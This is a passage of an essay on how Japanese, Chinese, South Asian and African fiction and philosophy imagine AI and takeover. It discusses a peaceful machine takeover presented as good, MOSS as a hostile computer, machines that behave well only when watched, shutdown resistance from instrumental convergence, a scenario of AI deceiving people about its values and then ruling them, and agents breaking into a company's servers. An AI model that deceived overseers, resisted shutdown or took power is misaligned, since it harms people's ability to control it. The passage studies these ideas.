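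In a 2010 article for The American Interest, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson had raised a similar worry about the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped virtual pet that Bandai launched in 1996. More than three million Japanese people owned one that year, and they had to feed and look after it or it would die. Robertson suspected that a child who obeys the demands of an electronic egg will not mind taking instructions from a humanoid robot as an adult. This is speculation about children who are now in their thirties, but Hase's novel depends on the same idea, that people yield to machines they care for.

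In Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis* (2006), machines have long run the planet, and the small groups of humans who survive believe that machines seized it in a war. An android named Ibis captures a travelling storyteller and, while his injury heals, reads him old stories about people and artificial minds. She then tells him that there was no war. People built machines that behaved better than they did, gradually gave up their place to them, and dwindled in number. The machines have been quietly keeping the survivors supplied, and they are carrying out the human dream of exploring space.

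This is an AI takeover, though a peaceful one. Yamamoto presents it as sad but good overall, and treats the rebellion story as a legend that keeps the survivors afraid of machines that would help them. A reader who worries about takeover could fairly object that the storyteller hears all this from one of the machines that took over.

### The case for techno-animism

The most common explanation for friendly Japanese robots is techno-animism. The anthropologist Anne Allison popularised the term in her 2006 book about Japanese toys, and Robertson set out the case in her 2010 article. The vital forces of Shinto, called *kami*, can be present in dolls, cars and robots as well as in nature. The Japanese word for life, *inochi*, can refer to the essential quality of a puppet as well as of a living being. In this sense, a robot is a living thing and belongs to the natural world.

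Some Japanese practices seem to support this. Temples and shrines hold services every year to thank broken sewing needles. Since 2015 a Buddhist temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, has held funerals for aibo, the robot dog that Sony first sold in 1999, and engineers then use the robots for spare parts. But these funerals are weak evidence of a belief in spirits. People may go because they miss a pet, which many owners elsewhere would understand.

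Many of the people in the best position to know reject the Shinto explanation. The roboticists Masahiro Mori and Hiroshi Ishiguro have both dismissed it as populist nonsense, although Mori does describe his own work in Buddhist terms. Jolyon Thomas, a scholar of Japanese religion, sees nothing in Shinto practice that suggests animism about robots and doubts that a priest would understand a question about it. Mori also wrote the best-known account of why robots frighten people. In a 1970 essay, he proposed that robots become more likeable as they grow more humanlike, until they are almost human and suddenly unsettle people. He called this dip in likeability the uncanny valley. Japanese engineers have studied such reactions for decades and removed the features that caused them, which suggests that their customers did not feel at ease with robots from the start.

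Even if techno-animism were widespread, it wouldn't mean that people imagined robots as safe. Japanese picture scrolls from several centuries ago tell of household tools that gain spirits in old age. Their owners throw them out during the year-end cleaning, and the tools, furious after long and loyal service, turn into demons and prey on people until Buddhist powers subdue them. This rebellion story is hundreds of years older than Čapek's. It is the best evidence that Japanese storytellers could arrive at the plot on their own, and it comes from the animist tradition that is supposed to explain why Japan lacks such stories.

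### The friendly robot as a policy

Robertson accepts Shinto as part of the explanation but puts more weight on population and politics. Japan's birth rate is low, and by a 1995 estimate the country would have needed more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force the same size. Its politicians preferred robots to immigrants. In 2007 Shinzo Abe's government launched Innovation 25, a plan for a robot-dependent way of life by 2025, with $26 billion for robot technology over ten years. Under the plan, household robots would look after children and elderly parents, and women would have more babies because they had less housework, with no change proposed to men's share of it.

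Many Japanese people whom Robertson met, especially conservative politicians and the elderly, preferred robots to foreign workers because robots bring neither cultural differences nor memories of Japan's wartime conduct. Affection for robots can therefore partly reflect unease about immigrants. In 2008 the foreign ministry appointed the fictional robot Doraemon an "anime ambassador".

Robots in Japan fell well short of their publicity. Robertson's 2010 article reported a forecast that nearly every Japanese household would own a robot by 2016, which did not happen. SoftBank introduced the humanoid Pepper in 2014 as a personal robot that could read emotions, and stopped making it in 2020 after about 27,000 units. In her 2018 book, *Robo sapiens japanicus*, Robertson criticised press releases and videos that present real robots as if they were as agile as fictional ones, according to the University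 of Michigan's *Jennifer Robertson Publishes New Book on Robots, Gender, Family, and the Japanese Nation*. Wenger (2021), in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, takes the book's main finding to be that designers and promoters use humanoid robots to reinforce conservative values. Officials and companies therefore had reasons to exaggerate the public's affection for robots, though this doesn't prove that the affection is fake.

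### Two ways to build a machine with feelings

If Japan and the West had opposite ideas about machines, their engineering should reflect the difference. White and Katsuno (2022), two anthropologists of technology, tested something close to this in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* by comparing the American field of affective computing with kansei engineering, a Japanese approach to design.

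Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded affective computing in the 1990s to build computers that recognise and express emotion. Engineers in the field needed a theory they could turn into code. They mostly used the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere show the same six basic emotions on their faces, because Ekman had also published a manual that breaks expressions down into numbered muscle movements. Psychologists have since disputed whether a face reveals a feeling so directly.

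Kansei engineering is older than affective computing. Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University began a programme of "emotional engineering" in 1970 and renamed it in 1988. *Kansei* means roughly sensibility, and Nagamachi wanted to translate a customer's feelings about a product into its design. Affective computing looks for signals that mean the same thing in everyone, while many kansei researchers think that feelings arise between a person, an object and a setting, and that culture shapes them. LOVOT, a furry robot on wheels with the weight and warmth of a baby and a nose that vibrates when pressed, draws heavily on this approach.

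White and Katsuno go on to challenge this apparent East-West contrast. The word *kansei* originally translated the English "sensibility" and Immanuel Kant's term *Sinnlichkeit*. A Japanese national project of 1991 measured stress through hormones in saliva, much as an affective computing laboratory might. Ekman's model helped shape the emotional software of aibo and Pepper, the companion robots that foreign journalists often present as typically Japanese, and LOVOT uses it too.

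Some *kansei* researchers still told the two anthropologists that Japanese work has heart, whereas the West has reason. Others were unhappy that colleagues left the word *kansei* untranslated, as though foreigners could not have it. They saw this as Orientalising themselves by selling their own country as exotic.

Foreigners have exoticised Japan in a less flattering way. In the 1980s, when Japanese cars were displacing American ones, American media portrayed Japanese office workers as robots. The media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins gave the name techno-Orientalism to this habit of picturing Asia as technologically advanced but strange, cold or threatening. The image of the robot-loving Japanese person is a kinder version of the stereotype, but it still presents Japanese people as unlike Westerners. White and Katsuno found the idea of a special bond between Japanese people and robots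 about as common among Japanese roboticists as among the foreign scholars who write about them, so each group can quote the other. In 2023, as talk of an AI apocalypse spread, New Savanna reposted the Astro Boy essay as a reminder that the Japanese "have a different view on such things".

### Grievances and goals

Japanese and Western stories still differ in how the revolts end. Tezuka's rebels nearly always have a grievance, and they can be persuaded to change their minds. The Blue Knight repents when he sees that a robot was willing to die for a human being, and the robot prince in "The Melanin Tribe" sets off to learn how to be good. The lesson is that people should treat robots fairly, which might be wise if machines ever come to have feelings. But fair treatment would do little about instrumental convergence, because a system that resists being switched off so it can finish its task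 has no grievance to settle.

Japanese fiction can't show that fears of an AI takeover are mistaken, but it does show that they aren't foreign to Japan, although most of the modern examples come after *R.U.R.* and owe something to it. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how many Japanese people share those fears. Some Japanese researchers also work on the subject, including Hiroshi Yamakawa, who has a programme on symbiosis between humanity and superintelligent AI. Japanese novelists are ahead of Hollywood in imagining how an AI could gain power without fighting for it, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. In Satoshi Hase's *Beatless*, the android Lacia can gain power because Arato wants to please her.

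## Chinese science fiction and philosophy on intelligent machines

China's earliest known story about a humanlike machine is in the *Liezi*, a book of Daoism, the philosophy of living in accord with the Dao, or Way, that nature follows. Its author probably worked in the third century CE but pretended to be writing much earlier. *Peculiar Devices* (Sun, 2025) retells the story, in which a craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that sings when someone presses its cheeks and dances when someone takes its hand. As the performance ends, the figure winks at the king's concubines, and the king orders Yan Shi's execution. To save himself, Yan Shi pulls the figure apart and shows that it is only wood, leather, resin and paint, with a full set of artificial organs inside. Without its heart it can't talk, and without its kidneys it can't walk. The king calms down and marvels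 that human skill can match the work of nature.

The figure does something its maker, Yan Shi, apparently never intended, and the king at first wants to punish him. But nobody in the story thinks Yan Shi was wrong to make an artificial person. The king admires him for it, whereas Rossum's invention in Čapek's play nearly ends humanity.

A. C. Graham, who translated the *Liezi* as *The Book of Lieh-tzü*, connects the automaton with a later saying in the book that the highest kind of man moves like a machine. Daoists thought people should act without a will that gets in the way, so an object with no will made a good model. Europeans tended to find the comparison offensive. This is evidence of how Daoists regarded a mindless machine, but it is little evidence of how they would regard one with plans of its own.

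### From obedient teachers to MOSS

Before the economic reforms of the late 1970s, Chinese science fiction writers barely distinguished computers, robots and AI, and wrote about all of them as obedient servants that educated people, according to Wu Yan, a scholar of the genre. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* reports that he said this in November 2020 at a seminar in the Global AI Narratives series.

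Between 1978 and 1983, as science fiction revived after the Cultural Revolution, writers began to ask what moral rules an intelligent machine should follow. In a 1981 story by Wei Yahua, a man marries a robot, and it ends badly for him because she obeys him in everything and never contradicts him. Later generations of writers worried about machines that hide their intentions and machines that rebel. Many recent stories are about competition between humans and a successor species.

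Machine rebellion therefore appeared late in this tradition, when Chinese writers were reading a lot of foreign science fiction. We can't tell from Wu's history whether they borrowed the fear or reached it by thinking about more capable machines. The worry about camouflage is arguably more useful than the fear of rebellion, since safety researchers' greatest fears include a system that behaves well only while people are watching.

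The best-known hostile machine in Chinese fiction is MOSS, the computer in the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), one of the biggest box-office successes in China's history. Humanity has fitted the Earth with engines to escape a dying sun, and MOSS runs the space station that travels with it. When Jupiter's gravity catches the planet, MOSS calculates that the Earth is lost and decides to save the station, which carries human embryos and seeds for a new start. An astronaut has to burn the computer's core before he can use the station to help the people below. The Liu Cixin novella on which the film is based has no such computer. The film's MOSS, with its red camera eye, plainly owes a lot to HAL.

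MOSS pursues the survival of human civilization in a way that would kill nearly every living person, though it has no grudge against anyone. In a credits scene in the 2023 prequel, it hints that it helped cause several of the disasters people had faced, and says the best way to continue human civilization is to destroy humanity. Many millions of Chinese viewers have therefore seen a clear picture of misaligned AI. At the seminar, the novelist Fei Dao used the first film to ask what would happen if people taught AI to treat them as MOSS does. He thought agents with such different values could find it extremely difficult to coexist and trust each other.

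### Small troubles and quiet surrenders

Much recent work is about less spectacular problems. Sanfeng, a researcher who also spoke at the seminar, urged writers to focus on the near future and the emotional and ethical conflicts AI already causes. He cited work by Xia Jia, Baoshu, Chen Qiufan and Hao Jingfang, and said that the British television series *Black Mirror* had influenced them enormously.

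Sanfeng also noticed that writers had followed a change in the technology. Early AI researchers tried to write rules for machines to reason with, whereas today's systems learn from data through networks loosely modelled on the brain. Xia Jia, Chen Qiufan and others have begun to write about how a learning system might acquire something like a soul. In Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy", a woman with depression lives with robots that may be helping her, and her story alternates with an invented one in which Alan Turing teaches a program to hold a conversation. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, Nummi (2022) reads Xia Jia's story as a picture of emotionally intelligent AI and Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" as a story about AI that nobody can explain.

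Sanfeng pointed to a Japanese novel, Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis*, as a hopeful future in which people and AI live together. Machines run the planet in that book, so his model of coexistence is also an AI takeover.

Chinese authors have also imagined people giving up power willingly. In Han Song's novel *Red Star Over America* (2000), which Nummi summarises, the United States of 2066 has collapsed into a second civil war, and China has become the only superpower by submitting to Amando, an AI that determines everyone's life in advance and makes people as happy as it can. Amando is no help when extraterrestrials land and declare China the Land of Promise, a phrase that is also a Chinese euphemism for a cemetery.

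In Liu Cixin's story "Taking Care of God," a race of gods loses control of its civilization even though its machines never do anything wrong. Two billion of these gods, now old and frail, arrive in spaceships and explain that they created life on Earth. Their machines had long ago become able to run and repair themselves, so the gods stopped learning, and by the time the ships began to fail, nobody remembered how they worked. The gods ask humanity to look after them in old age, as children should, and each family takes one in but soon tires of its guest.

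### Liu Cixin on a future without people

Liu, whose novel *The Three-Body Problem* made him the most widely read Chinese science fiction writer, has recently spoken about AI outside his fiction. *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (Chen, 2026), a report on an interview with him published in the state-run *Global Times* that October, quotes him as saying that the future AI points to "may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful". He reasoned that evolution prepared people for the Earth, not for the universe. Many people who fear an AI takeover would consider a future that does not belong to humans to be the catastrophe they fear.

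Liu also doubts that AI will suddenly overtake people and transform everything. He said people have options, including brain-computer interfaces: "If we cannot beat it, we can join it." But if AI passes the singularity, the point at which it surpasses humans, while people stay as they are, then AI becomes the alien and survival becomes the first concern.

Readers of his novels will not find the comparison with aliens reassuring. The second volume of the *Three-Body* trilogy, *The Dark Forest* (2008), contains an argument about why civilizations in space stay silent:

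1. Every civilization needs above all to survive.
2. Civilizations grow, but the amount of matter in the universe doesn't.
3. No civilization can be sure what another one intends, or whether the other trusts it.
4. A weak civilization can make a sudden leap in technology, so even a harmless neighbour may become dangerous.
5. The safest course on discovering another civilization is therefore to destroy it.

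Liu's argument resembles instrumental convergence in many ways. Conflict comes from the need to survive, limited resources and uncertainty, and doesn't require hatred. Liu applied the argument to aliens, so it isn't a forecast about AI, and its last step is open to doubt because an attack can reveal the attacker's position. Still, the idea that capable agents could be dangerous to one another whatever their feelings is central to the most famous work of Chinese science fiction.

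The *Global Times* had reported in 2025 that Liu thinks Chinese science fiction often imagines brighter futures than foreign science fiction. This may be true on average, but nobody at the seminar tried to measure it.

### The dispute over "Chineseness"

The organisers of the 2020 seminar asked the novelists what distinguishes Chinese science fiction from Western science fiction. Xia Jia, who also teaches Chinese literature, said the differences come from China's particular experience of becoming modern, not from any essential "Chineseness". Chen Qiufan went further and said that the genre's conventions and tastes come largely from the West. He said a whole generation of Chinese authors began by imitating Western ones, and their stories still belong to that tradition even when they contain Chinese elements. He thought that adding Chinese symbols was laboured and superficial, and hoped instead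 for a distinctly Chinese order of science and technology that writers could imagine from the inside.

Baoshu saw more continuity. He found that Chinese authors often write with a grand sense of history and draw on ideas such as lineage and filial piety, the duty that children owe their parents. "Taking Care of God" fits this description well. The family's obligation to the old is the Chinese element of the story, but E. M. Forster had already written about its danger, that people forget how their machines work, in England in "The Machine Stops" (1909).

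If Chen is right about the borrowing, fears of rebellion in Chinese stories aren't independent support for those fears. Calm in Chinese stories is also weak evidence of an ancient Chinese outlook.

### Bing Song's three reasons for calm

Philosophers are a better source of such an outlook, because some claim to have one. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, thinks AI has caused much less panic in China than in the West. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song gives three reasons, drawn from Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism.

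None of these traditions puts people above nature. The *Book of Changes* (*I Ching*), an ancient classic that shaped Confucian and Daoist thought, places humans in a single order with heaven and earth, and Buddhists count them as one kind of sentient being among many. Daoist lore is full of immortals, so a digital being could be just another being more powerful than us. These ideas would explain why some people don't feel humiliated by a cleverer machine. They are a weaker explanation for why those people wouldn't fear one, since a person who claims no special rank can still object to being killed or ruled.

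The *Book of Changes* also treats change as the normal state of the world, and Buddhists hold that everything is impermanent. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, who translated the book into German, as writing that there is "no situation without a way out". People who expect an AI takeover think it could be an exception, because nobody would be left with the power to find a way out. Accepting change in general doesn't address that argument, though the argument may be wrong.

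Finally, all three traditions begin ethics with self-cultivation. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers want people to examine their own conduct first, because unethical people can't make ethical machines. This is good advice, especially for preventing the misuse of AI, but a virtuous engineer can still reward the wrong behavior, as the designers of the tomato-watering agent did.

Song herself heavily qualifies this explanation. She writes that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people. Anyone who doubts this has no reason to fear a takeover, whatever they think about heaven and earth, so part of the calm comes from a forecast, not a philosophy of nature. That forecast has become much harder to defend since she wrote.

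She also reports that Chinese philosophers share Western worries about lost autonomy and purpose, and that Confucians seem to be the most alarmed. Confucian ethics rests on the family, and robots that look after elderly parents would take over one of its central duties. She concedes that a human-centred outlook is still common in rapidly industrialising China, which makes it harder to attribute the public's calm to a belief that humans are not central.

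Other philosophers have tried to place AI in the moral order. Li Chenyang and Yao Zhongqiu, cited in a Big Think excerpt from the collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (2025), suggest including AI systems in the Confucian ethic of graded love, in which people owe most to their families and progressively less to strangers, animals and things. In lecture slides for the University of Tokyo, Song similarly classes AI systems as *wu*, or things, with which people can share a universal camaraderie. These proposals concern how people should treat machines and would work well if the machines were friendly, but the takeover argument is about whether they would be.

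### Zhao Tingyang's case against teaching machines human values

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is not calm. He has written for years about superintelligence as a threat to human existence, and Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, introduced him to English readers with that comparison. Yet Zhao disagrees with most Western safety researchers about the remedy. Most of them work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match human values or intentions. Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argued that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values. His argument, which he has developed in several later texts, goes like this:

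1. Capability alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. Every useful machine outdoes people at something, and people can control any machine that isn't aware of itself.
2. The danger begins when a system can reflect on its own rules and rewrite them. Zhao calls this self-consciousness.
3. Hostility comes from desires, emotions and values, which give a creature something to fight for and someone to fight. Human beings, who have all three, are the most dangerous species on Earth.
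4. AI has no selfish genes, so it starts out without these motives.
5. Teaching AI human values would supply them. Since people's values conflict, it would also set the AI against everyone whose values differ from the ones it had learned.
6. Moral rules wouldn't hold it back. A self-aware system would treat a code that served only human beings as a kind of virus, and delete it.

At a forum at Tsinghua University in June 2025, Zhao opened by asking whether AI needs to align with people at all. The *China Youth Daily* reporter Li (李, 2025) writes that the audience laughed when Zhao said that people had done all the bad things on Earth. Zhao added that ethics can't reliably restrain people when there is money to be made, so he saw no reason to expect it to restrain AI. In the published version of the talk, he wrote that aligning AI with human nature and values carries "a risk of human species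 suicide", according to a translation posted by the forum user nfultz (2026).

Zhao's warning is partly fair. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models can pick up deceit and prejudice from it. But this happens in the early training that gives a model its abilities, before anyone tries to align it. Alignment is largely an attempt to suppress the traits Zhao fears. Most researchers want a machine that does what people intend, or what they would approve of after careful thought, rather than one that copies how people behave.

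The weaker step in Zhao's argument is the third. Instrumental convergence implies that a system can be dangerous without human desires. Zhao hopes that a superintelligence would have no preferences, and compares such a mind to the Buddha's. A mind like that might be safe, but it would be useless to the companies that build AI, which want systems that get things done. An AI could also compete with people for resources without having learned greed from anyone. Zhao's own safety conditions suggest that he sees this, since one of them, according to Ding, is a practically unlimited supply of energy, so that people and superintelligence don't have to compete.

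Zhao also wants a self-destruct mechanism that goes off if an AI tries to change its own program. He admits that a clever enough system might get around it, or that people might come to depend on the system so much that its destruction would ruin them too. He concludes that the only sure protection is to ban AI that can reflect on itself. In his 2022 book, reviewed in Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, he argues that such a ban needs a world political system, which he calls Tianxia ("all under heaven"), after an old Chinese term for the whole world. Even a benevolent superintelligence, such as the machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", would be a disaster in his view, because people would survive without being in charge of their own existence.

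Other speakers at Tsinghua agreed that aligning AI with human beings alone was a mistake, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed a joint alignment in which human values would change as well, and asked whether a superintelligence that hadn't harmed anyone might be entitled to privacy. He thought it might become a Buddha, because it could exceed people in altruism as well as in intelligence. But he also imagined people asking it for protection because they had created it, and the superintelligence asking why it should protect them when they never protect ants.

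*Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, a paper by Sun and Wang in a Chinese philosophy journal, describes how alignment could run backwards. An AI system first deceives people about its values, then people hand over their sovereignty to it, and finally it colonises them. Sun and Wang propose that we stop treating human beings as the only party that counts and build a balance between people and AI. Their outlook is much like Song's, yet they still describe a takeover, which suggests that the outlook doesn't rule out the fear.

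### Ancient texts and present attitudes

Song's explanation depends on old ideas still shaping what people in China feel. But the classics those ideas come from also contain warnings against machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic from around the fourth century BCE, a visitor finds an old gardener hauling water from a well jar by jar and tells him about a labour-saving device. The gardener replies that he already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who use machines end up with a machine-heart, a mind that schemes and calculates. Bertrand (2026), in *What’s left for us after AI?*, connects the gardener with Liu Yongmou, a philosopher in Beijing who worries less about machines becoming human than about people becoming machines.

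The Daoist classic *Tao Te Ching* links sharp tools among the people with disorder in the state. The Confucian *Book of Rites* prescribes death for those who confuse the masses with "bizarre skills, and peculiar devices". If surveys had shown that the Chinese public was terrified of AI, writers could have quoted these lines to explain the fear. Big Think's excerpt similarly points out that the thinkers Song cites to explain Chinese calm about AI belong to schools whose early members often criticized machines.

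The philosophers Song and Zhao draw opposite lessons from the *Book of Changes*. Song finds in it a reason to be at ease with change. Zhao takes from it the principle of *shengsheng*, the flourishing and continuation of life, and argues that people must never make anything that could end the human species.

Chinese myths are no more consistent in how they portray powerful beings. At an earlier workshop, in August 2020, the philosopher Gai Fei argued that Western stories show supernatural beings as superior or evil, whereas those in Chinese myths are often benign and treat people as partners. She suggested that people used to such beings would be less likely to see a superhuman AI as a rival. But demons in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West* regularly try to eat the travelling monk. Its hero, the Monkey King, fights the armies of heaven, and the gods can't control him until the Buddha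 traps him under a mountain. Zhao uses the Monkey King as a warning against creating a being that nobody can restrain.

Such texts may not have had much effect on what people did. Zhang Baichun, a historian of science who spoke at the same workshop, denied that philosophers' contempt for machines had held Chinese technology back, since inventions kept appearing in dynasty after dynasty. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* reports that Song herself summed up his point by saying that the old philosophies did not seem to inhibit the technologies. If the warnings didn't stop people from building machines then, there is little reason to think the more welcoming passages determine how people feel about AI now.

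Twentieth-century attacks on tradition make it even harder to assume that classical thought still shapes Chinese attitudes. Revolutionaries such as Chen Duxiu blamed tradition for China's weakness and called for "Mr. Science" in its place. A defender of Song's view could answer that habits of thought outlast the books that first expressed them, and that people can absorb a Buddhist attitude to change without reading a sutra. That may be true, but supporting Song's view would take evidence that people who hold these attitudes are less afraid of AI than their neighbours who don't, which quotations from the classics can't provide.

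Big Think's excerpt also cautions that claims of a natural sympathy between Chinese philosophy and AI can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. Japanese officials and robot companies had similar reasons to talk up their country's love of robots.

### The fear of falling behind

The rival explanation draws on much more recent history. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* traces the mood in China to memories of poverty and to the Century of Humiliation, the period after the Opium Wars when China, slow to industrialise, lost territory and control of its trade to foreign powers. Chinese schoolchildren learn a saying that backwardness invites beatings. Middle-aged technology entrepreneurs told the writer about growing up hungry and eating meat once a year. Some older people have gone from using ration coupons to paying by phone, and they see AI as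 another in a series of changes that have mostly made life better.

On this account, Chinese people are optimistic about AI partly because they are afraid of what would happen without it. The same hope goes back to the beginnings of Chinese science fiction. In Liang Qichao's unfinished novel *The Future of New China* (1902), foreign heads of state come to Nanjing in 2062 to celebrate a prosperous republic, and a descendant of Confucius lectures to an international crowd that understands Chinese. Liang had fled to Japan after a failed attempt to reform the imperial government, and he wanted his readers to believe that China could be the future.

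This explanation fits the history better than Song's because it can account for why a country whose classics warn against machines became so keen on them. It also allows for exceptions. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against driverless taxis, and pessimism is growing among the young, though few of them blame AI. But the evidence is mostly one writer's conversations and impressions, and the people who spoke about hunger were successful entrepreneurs, who have more reason than most to like technology. The contrast with gloomy American films is also too neat. The writer cites *The Wandering Earth* as a film that honours science and large-scale engineering, but doesn't mention MOSS.

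The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the optimism comes from Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas, it should be strong in Japan and South Korea, which share much of that heritage and are already rich, and weaker in poor countries with other religions. If it comes from the fear of falling behind, people in fast-growing countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia should be about as hopeful as people in China, and people in China should become less hopeful as memories of poverty fade.

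Neither explanation is a reason to think a takeover is unlikely. The fear of falling behind may even make a takeover more likely if it leads governments and companies to build powerful systems before they know how to control them.

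## Stories from South Asia, Africa, the Middle East, Singapore and Indigenous peoples

*Enthiran* (2010), a Tamil film from southern India directed by S. Shankar, is one of the most popular films about a robot rebellion. A scientist, Vaseegaran, builds a humanlike robot, Chitti, for the Indian Army. Rajinikanth plays both. At a safety review, Vaseegaran's old teacher Bohra orders Chitti to stab Vaseegaran, and Chitti tries to. The reviewers reject Chitti because it will obey anyone, so Vaseegaran gives it feelings to help it understand people. It then falls in love with his girlfriend, Sana, and ruins its own army trial when she turns it down.

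Vaseegaran hacks Chitti to pieces in a rage. Bohra, who has secretly been trying to make robots for terrorists, rebuilds it with a chip that makes it ruthless. Chitti kills Bohra, kidnaps Sana, makes an army of copies and occupies a research institute. After Vaseegaran removes the chip, a court orders Chitti's destruction, and it calmly takes itself apart. Years later, a schoolgirl in a museum asks why it was dismantled, and Chitti's head answers that it started to think.

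The film draws heavily on Hollywood, but it shows that a huge audience outside the West enjoys a rebellion story. Chitti is dangerous even before it has wishes of its own, because it will stab anyone it is told to.

### Satyajit Ray's servants and runaways

Cave and Dihal's collection has one chapter on South Asia, a ten-page study of Satyajit Ray by Upamanyu Pablo Mukherjee. Ray, the Bengali director of *Pather Panchali*, also wrote science fiction for young readers, including a series he began in 1961 about an inventor called Professor Shonku.

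Shonku builds a robot, Bidhushekhar, to go with him on a space voyage, and it does things he never designed it to do. In a diary passage that Rediff (2025) quotes, he wonders whether "an unseen force" works through his hands. Bidhushekhar lies to him repeatedly about the inhabitants of a planet called Tafa and then runs away. Shonku has lost control of the robot, but it does him no harm, and he is more puzzled than afraid.

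Ray also wrote about a more sinister machine. In "Professor Shonku and Robu", a German scientist who wants to buy Shonku's new robot, Robu, tries to kill Shonku. Robu tears off the attacker's head, revealing wires inside. The attacker is a robot that has locked up the real scientist and taken his place.

In "Anukul" (1976), a Calcutta man named Nikunja hires a robot servant from an agency. The agency warns him to speak to it politely and never to hit it, because it will respond with an electric shock. When a visiting uncle slaps the robot, it touches him with a finger and he dies. Nikunja, who has been running out of money, inherits the uncle's fortune.

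*Polite Machines And Anxious Humans* (2026) argues that *Anukul* departs from Western stories of rebellion because its courteous robot quietly unsettles social and economic hierarchies. This is largely right, though the robot does kill a man. Anukul doesn't try to take over anyone's house or country, and it enforces one rule that its owner accepted when he hired it. The story is about how people treat their servants, and it would make almost as much sense if Anukul were human.

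*Intelligence beyond artificiality* (2022) goes further and presents Ray's fiction as a postcolonial alternative to Western robot stories, which dwell on domination and the fear of being overthrown. This overstates the contrast, because Anukul is a hired servant who strikes back and the impostor in the Robu story has overthrown its maker.

In a talk summarised in Reuben College's *From SF to AI*, Mukherjee proposed grounding the history of AI as an idea in the literature, science and philosophy that independence movements in Asia and Africa inspired. Most histories begin instead with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States.

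### Algorithmic colonization

The main threat in Abeba Birhane's work is the company that owns the machine. Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, writes about real businesses, not fiction. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), she argues that Western technology companies now seek the kind of power over Africa that colonial governments once had, and get it through software and infrastructure instead of force. The process has several parts:

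1. A company gives itself authority. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was making a population map of most of Africa from satellite images and other data, and presented this as humanitarian help.
2. It brings in tools designed for other people's problems. Birhane's comparison is with breast cancer screening. Mammograms have worked in rich countries, but a 2019 study found that they don't effectively reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, see a doctor later and have fewer treatments available.
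3. Imports crowd out local products. Nigeria, one of Africa's more technically developed countries, imports 90% of its software.
4. Profits and decisions move abroad. Branch and Tala, two of the most prominent lending apps in Kenya, operate from California. Lenders of this kind judge borrowers by data from their phones, such as browsing history and location.

Birhane objects to a business model in which people far away profit from Africans without having to answer to them. She doesn't reject AI itself, or even AI made in the West, and she praises a Kenyan researcher's system that spots early disease in cassava plants.

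Some of Birhane's examples suggest that foreign ownership is only part of the problem. Vumacam, whose cameras in Johannesburg tend to flag Black manual workers as suspicious, is a South African company. The biometric identity scheme that could leave Kenyan minorities stateless belongs to Kenya's government, and Zimbabwe's government turned to China for face recognition. In each case, the people under the system can't hold its owner to account. Foreign ownership makes that worse, and it has spread to the internet's infrastructure. According to later research described by the Mozilla Foundation, undersea cables let Meta and Alphabet own infrastructure carrying up to 95% of Africa's internet traffic.

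Birhane also wants people to stop picturing AI as something that "exists and learns independent of those that create it". She writes that people create, control and are responsible for every system. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola similarly complains in an interview with The Republic (2025) that people talk about technology in Africa as though it acted by itself, without the agency of Africans.

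Birhane and Nyabola disagree here with people who expect a takeover. If people always control AI, a takeover can't happen, and talk of one distracts from the companies responsible. Birhane is right about responsibility, but a company can be responsible for a system it has failed to control, as OpenAI was in 2026 when its agents broke into another company's servers. If a much more capable system escaped its owner's control, Africans who depended on it would be especially badly placed, since they would never have had any power over it.

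Many Africans imagine AI more hopefully. *The Globalization of Artificial Intelligence* (Hassan, 2022) finds that African visions of AI have become tied to hopes for economic growth, progress and modernity. Birhane saw the same mood at a 2019 technology conference in Tangier, where enthusiasts drowned out the few people who raised possible harms.

### The ogbanje

In her chapter of Cave and Dihal's collection, Rachel Adams, a researcher on AI policy in South Africa, compares AI with the ogbanje. In the Igbo tradition of Nigeria, an ogbanje is a spirit child who is born, dies young and returns to the same mother, again and again. Ezinma, in Chinua Achebe's novel *Things Fall Apart* (1958), is a well-known example. Her mother has already buried nine children. A healer makes Ezinma show him where she has buried the stone that ties her to the spirit world, and he digs it up so that she will stay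 alive.

An ogbanje is a mind that lives in a family as a child while its loyalties lie elsewhere. Unlike a machine, it is not built or owned by anyone. The family loves the child, suspects it and tries to keep it. They fear that it will leave them to grieve, rather than that it will rule them.

The comparison partly fits AI, since people grow attached to systems whose inner workings they can't see. But the link to AI is Adams's own. The belief is evidence that Nigerians had a rich picture of a nonhuman mind long before computers, but not of what Nigerians think of AI today.

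### Jerusalem in 2120

"AI Oasis?" (2023), the chapter on the Arab world in Cave and Dihal's collection, grew out of a workshop in Cairo in October 2019. Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues had already reported on the workshop in *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (2021). They reject a common picture of the Middle East and North Africa as a "technology desert" without ideas of its own. Stories about artificial beings go back more than a thousand years there, and in "The City of Brass", from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a brass horseman shows travellers the way.

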